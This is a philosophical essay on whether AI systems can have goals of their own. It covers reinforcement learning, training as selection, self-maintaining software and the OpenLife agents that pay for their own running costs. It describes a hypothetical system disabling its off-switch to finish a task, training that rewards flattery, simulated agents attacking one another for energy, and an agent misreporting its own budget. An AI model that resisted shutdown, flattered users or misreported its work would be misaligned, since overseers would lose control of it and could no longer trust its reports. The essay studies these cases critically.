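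The overestimate is an error if the program is meant to measure accurately, but it makes sense if the program is meant to encourage people to seek help. We can't tell from the software which standard applies, because that depends on what the designers wanted it to achieve.

Popa therefore thinks human goals are part of what makes an AI system an agent. She borrows the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009, and accepts that an AI system can meet them by being distinct from its surroundings, acting by itself and following a norm. In her view, this gives it a minimal kind of agency, which Jaeger would deny. But people supply the norm, so the goal "does not belong to the AI itself". Her condition about norms is looser than the original, which required the norm to come from the system's own viability.

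She allows that AI systems can set sub-goals. The monitoring program might find that it should ask about sleep before it suggests a helpline. It would still do this to improve the user's health, the goal its designers chose.

Popa's practical concern is responsibility. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine does something its makers couldn't foresee, there may be nobody to blame. In one of his examples, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Popa replies that we can't even describe what went wrong without referring to human purposes. The robot did entertain the child by running around, but people also expect toys to be safe. She traces responsibility to the people and institutions that designed and approved the robot.

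Popa's argument is convincing for the toy and the monitoring program, which have nothing at stake. But Popa extends it to artificial organisms that could reproduce, because a research project would explain why they existed and behaved as they did. The plant breeders' crop is a counterexample. The breeders' purpose explains why the crop resists the fungus, but it isn't the only reason that resisting counts as success. To exclude AI systems, Popa's argument needs Jaeger's point that an AI system's existence doesn't depend on what it does.

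### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that bring more reward over time. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask how far this method fits the enactive idea of a norm. Sutton is one of the method's founders, so he has no obvious reason to understate what it can do.

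They separate the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether the criteria for success come from the system.

A program that learns to label photographs can't tell whether "cat" was the right answer until somebody supplies the correct label. A thermostat is better at detecting error because it continually measures how far the room is from the target temperature, but it registers only the present gap.

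Reinforcement learning can judge an action by what follows much later. Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else, and that each move of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1 per cent. A reward that arrives k moves later is then worth:

value now = 0.99^k

If sacrificing its queen guarantees the program a win 20 moves later, the sacrifice is worth 0.99^20, or about 0.82. A controller that tracked only the pieces on the board would register it as a setback.

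Rafiee and Sutton grant that this captures an important part of normativity, because evaluation happens within the system's own activity. But they deny that the criteria for that evaluation are the system's own, since people specify the reward function.

Researchers have tried to make the criteria less dependent on people. Some robots get a reward whenever their predictions improve, so they explore without anyone setting them a task. Other methods build new goals from what a system happened to achieve. Rafiee and Sutton consider this progress, but conclude that no method yet produces norms from the system's own organization. A researcher still decided that better predictions should count as success for the robots.

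In their 2009 paper *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Tom Ziemke make a similar objection to built-in motives. One robot had two extra inputs that its designer labelled "hunger" and "thirst". The inputs affected the robot's behaviour, but calling one of them "thirst" doesn't make the robot thirsty.

Rafiee and Sutton put language models in the same group as the photograph labeller, because the models learn to imitate human text and can't judge their answers without an outside signal. This description fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. But developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or code that passes a test. Rafiee and Sutton credit reinforcement learning with providing evaluation, so by their reasoning these models gain some of it, though the developers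 still choose what to reward.

Reversing the reward shows how little the machine contributes to the standard. If an engineer gives the chess program 1 for losing and 0 for winning, the same training will produce a program that tries to lose, and the new program will last just as long as the old one. No one could reverse a bacterium's standard this way, because a cell that expelled its sugar and kept its waste would soon die.

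### The three conditions applied to trained models

Mossio and colleagues wrote conditions C1 to C3 for living things, but we can also apply them to the weights of a trained model. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. They resemble a constraint because they shape the calculation of each move or word, and the calculation doesn't change them.

The case for the game player is strongest while it is still training. Its current weights determine its moves, and the training program uses data from the games to adjust those weights. The player's activity therefore helps produce its later weights, which is part of what C2 requires.

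But winning doesn't help maintain the player. The weights don't decay if it stops playing, and its games do nothing to preserve the chips or the training program. So C1 isn't met. Training may give different parts of the network different jobs, as C3 seems to require, but those jobs help the player win games, not stay in existence.

A deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Storage systems keep copies of the weights and correct errors, technicians replace broken drives, and power stations supply the electricity. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes AI systems as layered, with hardware supporting the computing infrastructure, which supports the trained model, which supports a service that institutions run. The model depends on this support but produces none of the hardware, so it clearly fails C2.

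C1 is less clear for the language model. Customers who like its answers pay the company, which gives the company a reason to keep the model running, so answering well helps the model persist. But cutting well also helps a kitchen knife persist, because its owner keeps it sharp, and nobody thinks the knife has goals. An agent that had to pay for its own computing would be a harder case.

| Condition | An enzyme in a bacterium | A game player's weights during training | A deployed language model's weights |
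|---|---|---|---|
| C1: it helps to maintain the system | Yes, by making membrane molecules | No, because winning maintains nothing | Only indirectly, through paying customers |
| C2: the system helps to make and maintain it | Yes | Partly, because the player's games help shape its weights | No, because people and their equipment do this |
| C3: the system makes several structures that maintain it in different ways | Yes | No, because the parts help it to win | No, because the parts help it to produce text |

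Someone might answer that the relevant system is the company together with its computers and the model. The company maintains the model, and the model helps maintain the company. It is doubtful that a company is a closed system, for the same reasons that apply to cities. But even if it is, the model would have a function in the company as a heart does in a body. The norm would then come from the company's survival, which is close to what defenders of this position already believe.

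### Machines that protect themselves

Self-protection can follow from almost any task, so an AI system that resisted being switched off wouldn't necessarily have a stake in its own existence. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, because a system that no longer runs usually can't reach its goal.

Suppose engineers train a system only to transcribe an archive, which takes ten hours. There is a 30 per cent chance that an operator will switch it off before it finishes. The system could disable the switch in five minutes, and it would then be almost certain to finish. A system that always takes the action most likely to complete the task will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

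Fourie explains such behaviour with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which covers whatever must be the case for a certain end to come about. A bed, for example, has to be stable and roughly level only because people want to sleep on it, not because anything in the nature of wood requires it. In the same way, the transcribing system has to keep running only because somebody wants the archive transcribed.

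Now suppose the engineers change the task to freeing space on the server as quickly as possible, and the system's own files take up most of the space. The same kind of calculation then favours deleting the system, because it protected itself only while doing so served the task.

The machine's survival serves its goal, but on the organizational view, a bacterium has the goal of reaching sugar because sugar keeps it alive. If its survival didn't depend on sugar or anything else the sugar affects, nothing about the bacterium would make reaching sugar a success.

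This difference doesn't prove that the machine's goal is derived. A dying novelist may want to live just long enough to finish her book, and finishing it is still her own goal. But the transcription example does show that self-protection is poor evidence of a goal of one's own, because a system can protect itself for the sake of a task somebody else gave it.

A derived goal does not make the behaviour any safer either. Fourie thinks engineers should expect such tendencies and manage them, for instance by having systems plan over shorter periods, which gives them less reason to preserve themselves or gather resources.

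### Organisms did not choose their goals either

The obvious objection is that no bacterium chose to seek sugar. Natural selection shaped its receptors, and its parent cell made the first ones it had. If an AI system's goals aren't its own because something else put them there, then a bacterium's goals aren't its own either.

Popa answers that natural selection only looks like a designer. Selection has no purposes to pass on, so the bacterium's goals can't be selection's. Like selection, AI developers keep behaviours that work and discard those that don't, but they do so for a purpose.

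That shows only that the bacterium's goals don't belong to anyone else, not that they belong to the bacterium. It also creates a problem when training produces a goal nobody wanted. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Its designers wanted it to get the coin, so running to the end wasn't their goal. If the program has no goals of its own, this goal doesn't belong to anyone. Strictly, then, the position should be that an AI system's goals are its designers' or nobody's.

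A better reply is that an organism's goals can be its own without being chosen. Jaeger says that agency in his sense requires neither thought nor intention. When he writes that organisms "set" their own goals, he means that the way they keep themselves in existence makes some outcomes successes and others failures. A bacterium that never reaches food will fall apart, whereas the game-playing program will remain on the disk whether it reaches the coin, the right-hand end or neither.

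This reply answers the objection, but it makes the position depend on the disputed claim that self-maintenance creates standards of success, and on how engineers build AI systems now. It doesn't rule out that a system could have goals of its own even if it is made of silicon, trained and designed by humans. If engineers built a machine that had to maintain itself to keep existing, the fact that they chose its goals would no longer show that those goals were only theirs.

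## The case that a built system can have goals of its own

There are four arguments that a system people built could have goals of its own. The first is that how a system came to exist doesn't matter to whether its goals are its own. The second is that training gives a system functions, much as natural selection gives them to organs. The third is that a program could maintain itself, and the fourth is that a system could change the goals it started with. These arguments rely on different ideas of what makes a goal a system's own, so one can succeed even if another fails.

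### A bacterium built by chemists

On the organizational account, a system's norms depend only on how it maintains itself now, so a working bacterium that chemists assembled from bottled ingredients would have the same norms as a natural one, whatever the chemists wanted.

Nobody has built a whole bacterium this way, but in 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesized the entire genome of one, more than a million letters long, and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell started making the proteins that the new genome specified, and its descendants grew and divided. The researchers had also encoded their names and a few quotations in the DNA. The genes that help build the membrane have a function in the cell because they help maintain it. The cell also copies the quotations whenever it divides, but they have no function in it because they don't help maintain it,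 and a mutation that garbled one would matter only to people.

The same designers put both kinds of DNA there on purpose, so being designed doesn't by itself make a norm derived. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues left artefacts for later work, but their conditions are consistent with this conclusion.

Suppose chemists build a bacterium to digest spilled oil. In water with both oil and sugar, it eats the sugar and ignores the oil. It fails at the job its makers gave it but does well by its own norms. If oil is the only food available, digesting it is a success by both standards. On the organizational account, a designer's goal can become the system's own if reaching it helps keep the system going.

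Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. He also counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so even he should accept that something made in a laboratory could have goals of its own.

History matters more on the selected-effects account. Davidson's accidental double has no selected functions, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) adds that the double would then seem to have no thoughts about anything. But the chemists made their bacterium deliberately. If they copied its parts from natural bacteria, the parts have the functions of the originals. If they invented a new part, Millikan would say it gets its function from their intentions. So she and the organizational theorists can agree that the new part has a function but disagree about its source.

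The example removes one objection to AI systems having their own goals, but it does little to show that a language model has them, because a language model doesn't maintain itself as the chemists' bacterium does.

### Training as selection

The selected-effects account requires a history of selection, not self-maintenance, and training may provide one.

A neural network usually starts with random weights. Training compares its output with the desired output and calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong it was. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This method is called gradient descent, and for a single weight w the rule is:

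new w = w − η × (dL/dw)

Here L is the loss, dL/dw is how quickly the loss rises as w increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the loss is (w − 3)², w is 1 and η is 0.1. Then dL/dw is −4, so w rises to 1.4. The next step raises it to 1.72, and further steps bring it close to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in this way.

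Training can produce patterns of weights that no engineer designed and that exist because they reduced the loss. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein conclude in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that a pattern's function depends on its role in reducing the loss. They are mainly interested in whether language models represent things, and they apply teleosemantics, the theory that what an internal state represents depends on what selection favoured it for. Most work on training as selection concerns representation in this sense, but it relies on claims about function that would apply to goals too.

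The obvious objection is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent computes the direction in which to change each weight. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial disanalogy. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers the objection but still classes gradient descent as cumulative selection, with the weights as the features that change.

Selection also requires competing variants, which seem to be missing because training normally adjusts one network at a time. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) locates these variants inside the network. The random starting weights contain many patterns that could become useful, and training strengthens those that reduce error and weakens the rest. Reinforcement learning resembles selection even more closely, because a model's answers vary partly at random and the rewarded ones become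 more likely, much as Garson's infant keeps the cry that brings its father.

The lack of randomness probably doesn't defeat the argument. Wright's formula requires only that a thing is there because of what it does. A weight meets this requirement if training increased it because the increase reduced the loss.

A better objection is that people control the process. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares training to breeding because developers choose the text a model learns from and design the rewards. If breeders want dogs with short legs so that the dogs can enter burrows, we would naturally say that the purpose of the short legs comes from the breeders.

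But training can also favour something that nobody wanted. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer factual questions correctly and hires people to rate its answers. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training will strengthen the weights that make the chatbot agree with whoever is asking. On the selected-effects account, producing agreement is the function of those weights, even if the company never intended it and doesn't know about it.

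A conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), defends a rival view on which these weights don't have that function. It proposes that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is what it contributes to that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded, and telling people what they want to hear contributes nothing to this function.

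Engineers often don't know what the components do, and Hurshman argued in 2024 that such components therefore can't get functions from the engineers' intentions. The abstract gives a counterexample, Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming plates was a function of the minerals because it contributed to what the builders intended.

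On the selected-effects account, the chatbot's weights are doing what they are for when it flatters people, while on the intention-based account the chatbot is failing. The abstract's main argument for the second verdict is that researchers who examine a model's components usually want to explain how well it does the job people use it for now. But some look to the model's training instead. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes the researcher Naomi Saphra as saying that "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", which adapts a famous remark about biology and evolution. We can accept both approaches, using a model's training to explain why it flatters people and its users' purposes to explain why they complain.

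A model's function can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy. The comparison supports the claim that a model has functions besides predicting the next word. However, Play-Doh became a toy because children played with it, so the example fits the intention-based account better than the selected-effects one. Defenders of the selected-effects account can instead point to later stages of training. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers training history, including the later stage that rewards answers people prefer, as a source of a model's standards of success.

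Selected functions may also be narrower than we expect. Fintan Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026) examines an algorithm that turns each word into a list of numbers. Mallory argues that these lists describe the contexts in which words appear. On that view, the list for "rain" would describe which words tend to occur near "rain" and would not directly describe the weather.

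If training is a form of selection, it can therefore give a system goals that are its own in the sense that no other agent conferred them. This doesn't show that the system has anything at stake, because the chatbot is no better off for agreeing with people. The goals identified this way can also match what the designers wanted rather than what the system does. In Langosco's video game, the program got its reward from the coin, so running to the right presumably became common because it led to the coin. A selected-effects theorist can say that running to the right was for reaching the coin, and that the program goes wrong when it runs past one.

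Two papers suggest that a history of selection is the wrong thing to look for. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what states represent within a system that already has the right organization, not how such a system arises. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that organisms connect words to the world and that language only coordinates with this. Both arguments resemble Christensen and Bickhard's complaint that selection can act only on systems that are already organized. But someone who thinks a history of selection is enough for a heart to have a function has no reason to require more than that for a network to have one.

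### Self-maintenance in software

Jaeger concedes that a program could reproduce the organization of a living thing. Researchers have long known how to make self-copying patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some other systems, operations can rewrite their own program's rules. Jaeger notes that current AI methods don't work like this, because their instructions and computing environment stay fixed.

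He doubts that such a program would be alive, partly because of mathematical arguments, from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and others, that a computer simulation of an organism must always be incomplete. He also points out that programs don't make their own hardware. To overcome this, a program would have to build its own hardware to suit its own goals, which he thinks would require a new kind of computing and much more adaptable materials.

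A computer that adds two numbers really does add them, but a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, so we need to know whether self-maintenance is more like addition or more like a storm. The cell that Barandiaran and Egbert simulated is like the storm, because when it dies, a number in the computer falls to zero and the program carries on.

Software could come closer to real self-maintenance. Suppose engineers build a computer memory in which half the stored instructions become unreadable every ten hours unless something rewrites them. The memory holds three routines. One finds damaged instructions, another rewrites them from spare copies, and the third keeps track of where the spares are. Each routine does its job for all three, so if any of them stops working, they will all eventually become unreadable. Both the decay and the work that prevents it are physical. The routines make different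 contributions and depend on one another, so they seem to meet Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure.

Critics could object that the engineers chose to make the memory decay and could switch the decay off, so that the routines would last without doing anything. Nobody can do this for a bacterium, since freezing it slows its decay only by stopping its activity as well. But anyone who accepts that the chemists' bacterium has its own norms should be wary of this objection, because as long as the memory decays, the routines depend on their own work to last, whoever set up the decay.

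Jaeger's point about hardware is harder to answer. The processor carries out every step of the rewriting, as a ribosome carries out every step of building a protein, but the routines do nothing to maintain it. A bacterium doesn't make the flask it lives in, but it does make its own ribosomes. The routines are more like a virus, which can copy itself only by using the ribosomes of a cell it has infected. Whether they do enough to have a norm depends on how much of its own maintenance a system must do, which the definition of closure doesn't specify.

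Even if the routines had a norm, it would be to keep their instructions readable. Suppose the engineers added a program that translated letters from Polish. Translating well would become a norm for the whole system only if it helped preserve the instructions. An AI system could therefore maintain itself without the tasks people gave it becoming its own goals.

Norms of habit might offer an easier way, because the habits that Barandiaran and Rama describe don't have to keep a body alive. An AI agent might, for example, read its notes at the start of each day, act on them, rewrite them at the end, and delete any note it hasn't used for a week. A note about checking every calculation twice would last only while the agent kept checking, and other notes might come to rely on it. This looks something like a web of habits, but it depends on the deletion rule. Without that rule, the notes would stay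 on the disk whether or not the agent used them. The link between failure and survival is also as loose as it is for infants, because one bad calculation is unlikely to threaten the agent's other habits.

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), an article in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to do without survival altogether. It uses the term "synthetic teleology" for an engineered ability to generate and regulate goals through continual self-evaluation. The article expresses this in an equation:

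Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δ, Eₜ)

The symbols stand for the following:

- **Gₜ** is the system's goal at time t, and Gₜ₊₁ is its goal at the next step.
- **Sₜ** is what the system has registered about its situation, such as search results or its own records.
- **Δ** is the gap between the outcome it intended and the outcome it got.
- **Eₜ** is the set of limits on what it may do, such as a budget or safety rules.
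- **f** is the rule that works out the new goal from all of these.

In the article's example, an agent starts with the goal of writing a survey of agentic AI in finance. It finds very few papers on the subject and has limited time, so it changes its goal to a survey of agentic AI in general, with a subsection on finance. The article argues that the agent has revised its own objective, not merely chosen better actions.

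A simple thermostat doesn't fit the equation, but a slightly better one does, because the equation puts no limits on f. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room is stuck at 15, and the householder has limited how much gas the boiler can burn. If the thermostat lowers its set point by one degree whenever the gap has been more than three degrees for an hour, then G falls from 20 to 19. The thermostat has revised its goal in response to a gap and a limit, but nobody would conclude that the goal now belongs to it.

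The survey example has the same weakness. The new goal was an improvement if the user wanted a useful overview, but if the user wanted to know whether anyone had studied agentic AI in finance, the agent should have kept its goal and reported that hardly anyone had. The equation doesn't determine which goal was right, because that depends on what the user wanted.

The article accepts that the mechanism isn't equivalent to biological viability, and calls what the agent maintains "computational coherence". It also accepts that designers' intentions start the system off, but denies that they can fully determine what the system does later. That denial is plausible, but even if designers lose control of a system's goals, it doesn't follow that the system has goals of its own.

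### Changing a final goal

The survey agent changed its plan for a task, but Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that an AI system could change its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it can choose its actions without human guidance, even though its purpose stays fixed. Philosophers usually use the word in a stronger sense, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. Totschnig claims only that a system that is autonomous in this sense is possible in general, not that anyone could build one today.

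People who write about the long-term risks of AI, including Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, usually think that a rational system wouldn't change its final goal. It would judge the change by the goal it already had, and abandoning a goal is normally a poor way to achieve it. Suppose a system's only goal is to win at chess, and it expects to win 900 of its next 1,000 games. If it switched its goal to painting, it would win none of them, so it has a strong reason not to switch.

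Totschnig thinks this argument makes questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. A general AI would develop an understanding of the world and of itself, as people do, and might change its final goal in the process. Suppose people tell a system to keep a river in its natural state, and it learns that people have dammed and straightened the river for 800 years and that nobody can say what its natural state would now be. The system can't judge the alternatives by the old goal, because that goal relied on a mistaken view of the river. Defenders of the usual view can say that the system is only working out what the goal meant. But if several answers fit the instruction equally well, the people who gave it haven't settled which one the system should adopt.

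Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, support part of Totschnig's conclusion. They say that people still specify most AI systems' goals, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and that the systems can choose only sub-goals and plans. But they argue that agency doesn't have to work this way, because animals and people also form and change their final goals. They suggest that being able to do so makes an agent more flexible when its circumstances change.

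If an AI system changed its final goal, the new goal still might not be intrinsic in the organizational sense. The seven capacities that Chai and Railton say make up agency include planning, learning and acting without outside control, but not self-maintenance. A system could have all seven and last just as long whether or not it reached its new goal. A bacterium can't decide to stop seeking sugar, yet on the organizational account seeking sugar is its own goal. The ability to revise goals is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for intrinsic norms.

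Revision may still matter for another kind of ownership. MacSwiney's refusal to eat was his own because he had committed himself to it, although it led to his death. If an AI system could consider its goals, reject some and stand by others, it might own them similarly. But it is hard to say what standard it would use. If it judged its goals by values that came from its training, developers could be said to have chosen the new goals indirectly. Yet people also judge their goals by values they got from their parents and teachers, and we don't usually conclude that those goals belong to the parents. Totschnig's argument is best read as a challenge to the idea that all ownership depends on self-maintenance, since it gives no reason to think that a system that revises its goals has anything to lose by doing so.

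### A model whose sales pay for its upkeep

When a company sells access to an AI model, performing well for users can help the model to last. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. So many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Suppose a model brings in $10 million a month and costs $6 million to run. If its answers get worse and monthly revenue falls to $5 million, the company running it will probably withdraw it. The model's activity therefore contributes to the conditions of its own existence, which seems to fit the organizational account of a norm.

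We can find out whose norm it is by looking for cases where the model's survival and the company's success conflict. Suppose the company replaces the model with a new one that brings in the same $10 million but costs only $3 million to run, so its monthly profit rises from $4 million to $7 million. The old model never gave a bad answer, yet withdrawing it is a success for the company. Similarly, a cell can break down an enzyme that still works and make a different one it needs more. The enzyme has a function, but the standard for what it does comes from the cell.

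The standard for a good answer also depends on what customers want. If they started paying more for flattery than for accuracy, the same loop would preserve a model that flattered them. The standard would have changed without any change in what the model needed to run.

The fact that the loop passes through people's choices doesn't by itself show that the norm isn't the model's. Maize has a similar loop. Its kernels stay firmly attached to the cob, so it can hardly spread unless people sow it, and farmers sow the varieties that sell. But between sowing and harvest, each plant takes in water and builds its own roots and leaves, so a drought would harm it even if the farmer had gone out of business. The model does no comparable work, because staff and suppliers do everything that keeps it running.

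If the loop has a norm, the norm belongs to the company. But the loop may not have one, because it probably fails Montévil and Mossio's requirement of direct dependence, as most cities do. In that case, the only standards involved would be those of the people who buy, sell and maintain the model.

The case would be stronger if the model handled more of its own upkeep. For example, it might receive the money, choose which computers to rent and stop running if it couldn't pay, roughly as the agents in OpenLife do. It would still depend on other people's power stations and chip factories, but no manager would have to decide that it was worth keeping.

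## A test case: language-model agents that must pay to keep running

Researchers at the Japanese company Alternative Machine and the University of Tokyo have built agents that come close to this. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports on six AI agents that had budgets for their own running costs and no assigned task. If an agent's budget ran out, it would stop, which the researchers counted as death. They wanted to know whether such agents could keep themselves going on the open internet.

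A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so each agent depends on text files. When a timer wakes the agent, the software gives the model these files, which include a description of who the agent is and a policy on how to act. The model can then read messages, write, run programs and post online. It can also rewrite the files, so its changes carry over to the next session. The software subtracts the cost of each call to the model from the agent's budget.

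The first agent, sami, started on 27 March 2026. Both sami and uro ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agent named "me" on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nyx on Gemma 4, which was hosted on a local computer. People created the agents' accounts, repaired faults and added tools, often at the agents' request, but they didn't direct what the agents did each day. The paper covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June.

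### Income and upkeep

At first the timer woke sami every five minutes, day and night. Each overnight waking cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it, so the agents could make their money last.

Saving money wasn't enough to keep the agents running, and none earned enough before the starting balance of $600 ran out. Masumori and colleagues blame this partly on the agents' software and partly on the internet, where many sites demand a phone number or a test meant to keep out bots. From 9 May, the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day instead of letting them stop, so they never carried out the threat of shutdown that the experiment depended on.

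On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays, the first income that an OpenLife agent earned on its own. In *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*, the agent, writing as samiopenlife, reports eleven sales by 12 August, worth $55 in total. That is about a dollar a day, or a fifteenth of the allowance. The agent adds that Masumori set up the online shop and the payments, which it couldn't do itself.

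Such posts need checking, because a language model can write false statements about itself. In an earlier post, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife claims a budget of $30 a day and $50 from a client. The researchers' figures imply that sami had received no more than about $1,140 by then. Since $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, the model may have multiplied a wrong daily figure. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) recommends comparing what agents write about themselves with other evidence, and the researchers' budget logs would be the obvious evidence to check first.

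No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The same team has written a follow-up with data up to 14 July, but it covers the agents' reports about themselves. samiopenlife (2026) describes this follow-up in *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me*.

### Measuring spontaneity and difference

Masumori and colleagues report that the agents became more spontaneous and more different from one another. To measure spontaneity, they sorted about 10,500 messages the agents posted on Discord, an online chat service. A message counted as a reaction if anyone else had posted in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Nearly all early messages were reactions, but spontaneous ones later became the majority.

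This rule misclassifies some messages. A reply that took 20 minutes counts as spontaneous, and a new idea posted 10 minutes after an unrelated message counts as a reaction. The rule also makes agents look more spontaneous when the chat is quiet, because fewer messages come soon after another. This may have helped keep the spontaneous share high after 9 May, when the total number of messages fell, but it wouldn't explain why spontaneous activity climbed so steeply before then.

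To measure difference, the researchers used only what the agents wrote without an incoming message. A program turned each piece of text into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. The researchers then calculated a silhouette score, which for a single text is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the text's average distance from the same agent's other texts, and b is its average distance from the texts of the most similar other agent. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2. An average score near 0 means the agents' texts overlap, and one near 1 means each agent's texts form a tight group of their own.

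The average was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and stayed well above its starting level through June. In the Discord chat, it stayed near zero throughout. The agents had therefore come to write about different things when they worked alone. This fits their output, since uro has composed more than a thousand pieces of music and liv makes animations from text characters.

The agents' different underlying models may account for some of the gap, though a constant difference between models wouldn't explain why it grew. A simpler explanation for the growth is that each agent starts a session by reading its own files and then adds to them, so an early interest tends to reinforce itself. Masumori and colleagues say the score reflects the agents' concerns and behaviour, not a stable personality.

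### The wording of the instructions

The rise in spontaneity is hard to interpret, mainly because the researchers changed the agents' instructions shortly before it. They had built OpenLife on a platform called OpenClaw, whose standard instructions describe the model as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and tell it not to pursue self-preservation. The platform also kept the agents silent unless someone addressed them. In late April the researchers removed all this and described each agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also relabeled the speakers in the agents' conversation records from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

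Spontaneous activity then rose sharply. The researchers say the new instructions plausibly caused much of the change, and they can't cleanly separate this effect from behaviour that emerged by itself. A model no longer told to keep quiet will probably post more, whether or not it has goals of its own.

The timing is also uncertain. In *Week 1*, sami openlife dates the removal of the ban on self-preservation to sami's fifth day, several weeks before the date in the paper. The researchers may have changed sami's instructions before the other agents', or sami's account may be wrong.

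Sami's creator also told it what running out of money meant. In *$600 to Live*, sami openlife reports that its first instruction was "Live freely", and that on the third day its creator said that once the money was gone it must "earn your own living or die". If this is accurate, sami didn't have to discover that its survival was at stake.

Two simulations suggest how much such wording can matter. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and reaching an energy source added 50. Agents could also share energy, attack one another for it, or use 150 units to reproduce. The researchers didn't tell the agents to survive, but did tell them that an agent without energy would die and that agents could "attack and kill" others to get their energy.

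In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. The researchers then repeated the test after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". In another test, they told an agent to fetch treasure, either by a safe route or through poison that the instructions described as deadly.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in a "game" | Went for treasure by the safe route | Went for treasure through poison |
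|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, and that these come from reasoning about survival in the human writing the models learn from. Their evidence is thin. The percentages fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. If the extra sentence had no effect and six of the twelve trials would have ended in an attack anyway, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. If the effect is real, it counts against a survival instinct, because the agents needed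 energy just as badly in the "game".

The treasure test is ambiguous too. A dead agent can't collect treasure, so the agents may have avoided the poison in order to complete the task, which is the usual explanation for self-protection in goal-directed systems. The three models that always went through the poison made only about half as much progress as they did on the safe route, so the poison probably stopped them before they reached the treasure.

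*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because it changed the agents' goal while keeping the threat of running out of energy the same. Its five agents used energy whenever they generated text and gained it by answering exam questions correctly. An agent with no energy stopped until another agent gave it some. All the agents were told to stay active, but their goal was to maximize their own energy in some runs and the group's in others.

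Under the group goal, agents began giving energy away to restart others, which sometimes left the givers without enough to keep running. They needed energy just as much under both goals, so the instructions must have caused the change. A bacterium's need for sugar doesn't depend on instructions in this way. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" only as an analogy.

### What each account implies

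The OpenLife agents fare best under Bickhard's account, because it allows a system to be only partially self-maintaining. An agent can make its money last longer by waking less often, and can earn more by selling a book. The agents also changed strategy when something wasn't working, which looks like recursive self-maintenance. For example, when their mass posting drew little response, they turned to writing that only they could produce.

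They could also learn from mistakes. An unsolicited email gave liv an access key for an online service, and liv ran a command with the key before checking that the sender was legitimate. Running the command presupposed that the sender was honest. Afterwards the agents began recording how far they trusted each contact. In this they resemble Bickhard's frog more than his bacterium, which can't discover that saccharin isn't food. But an assistant that didn't have to pay to keep running could have learned the same lesson.

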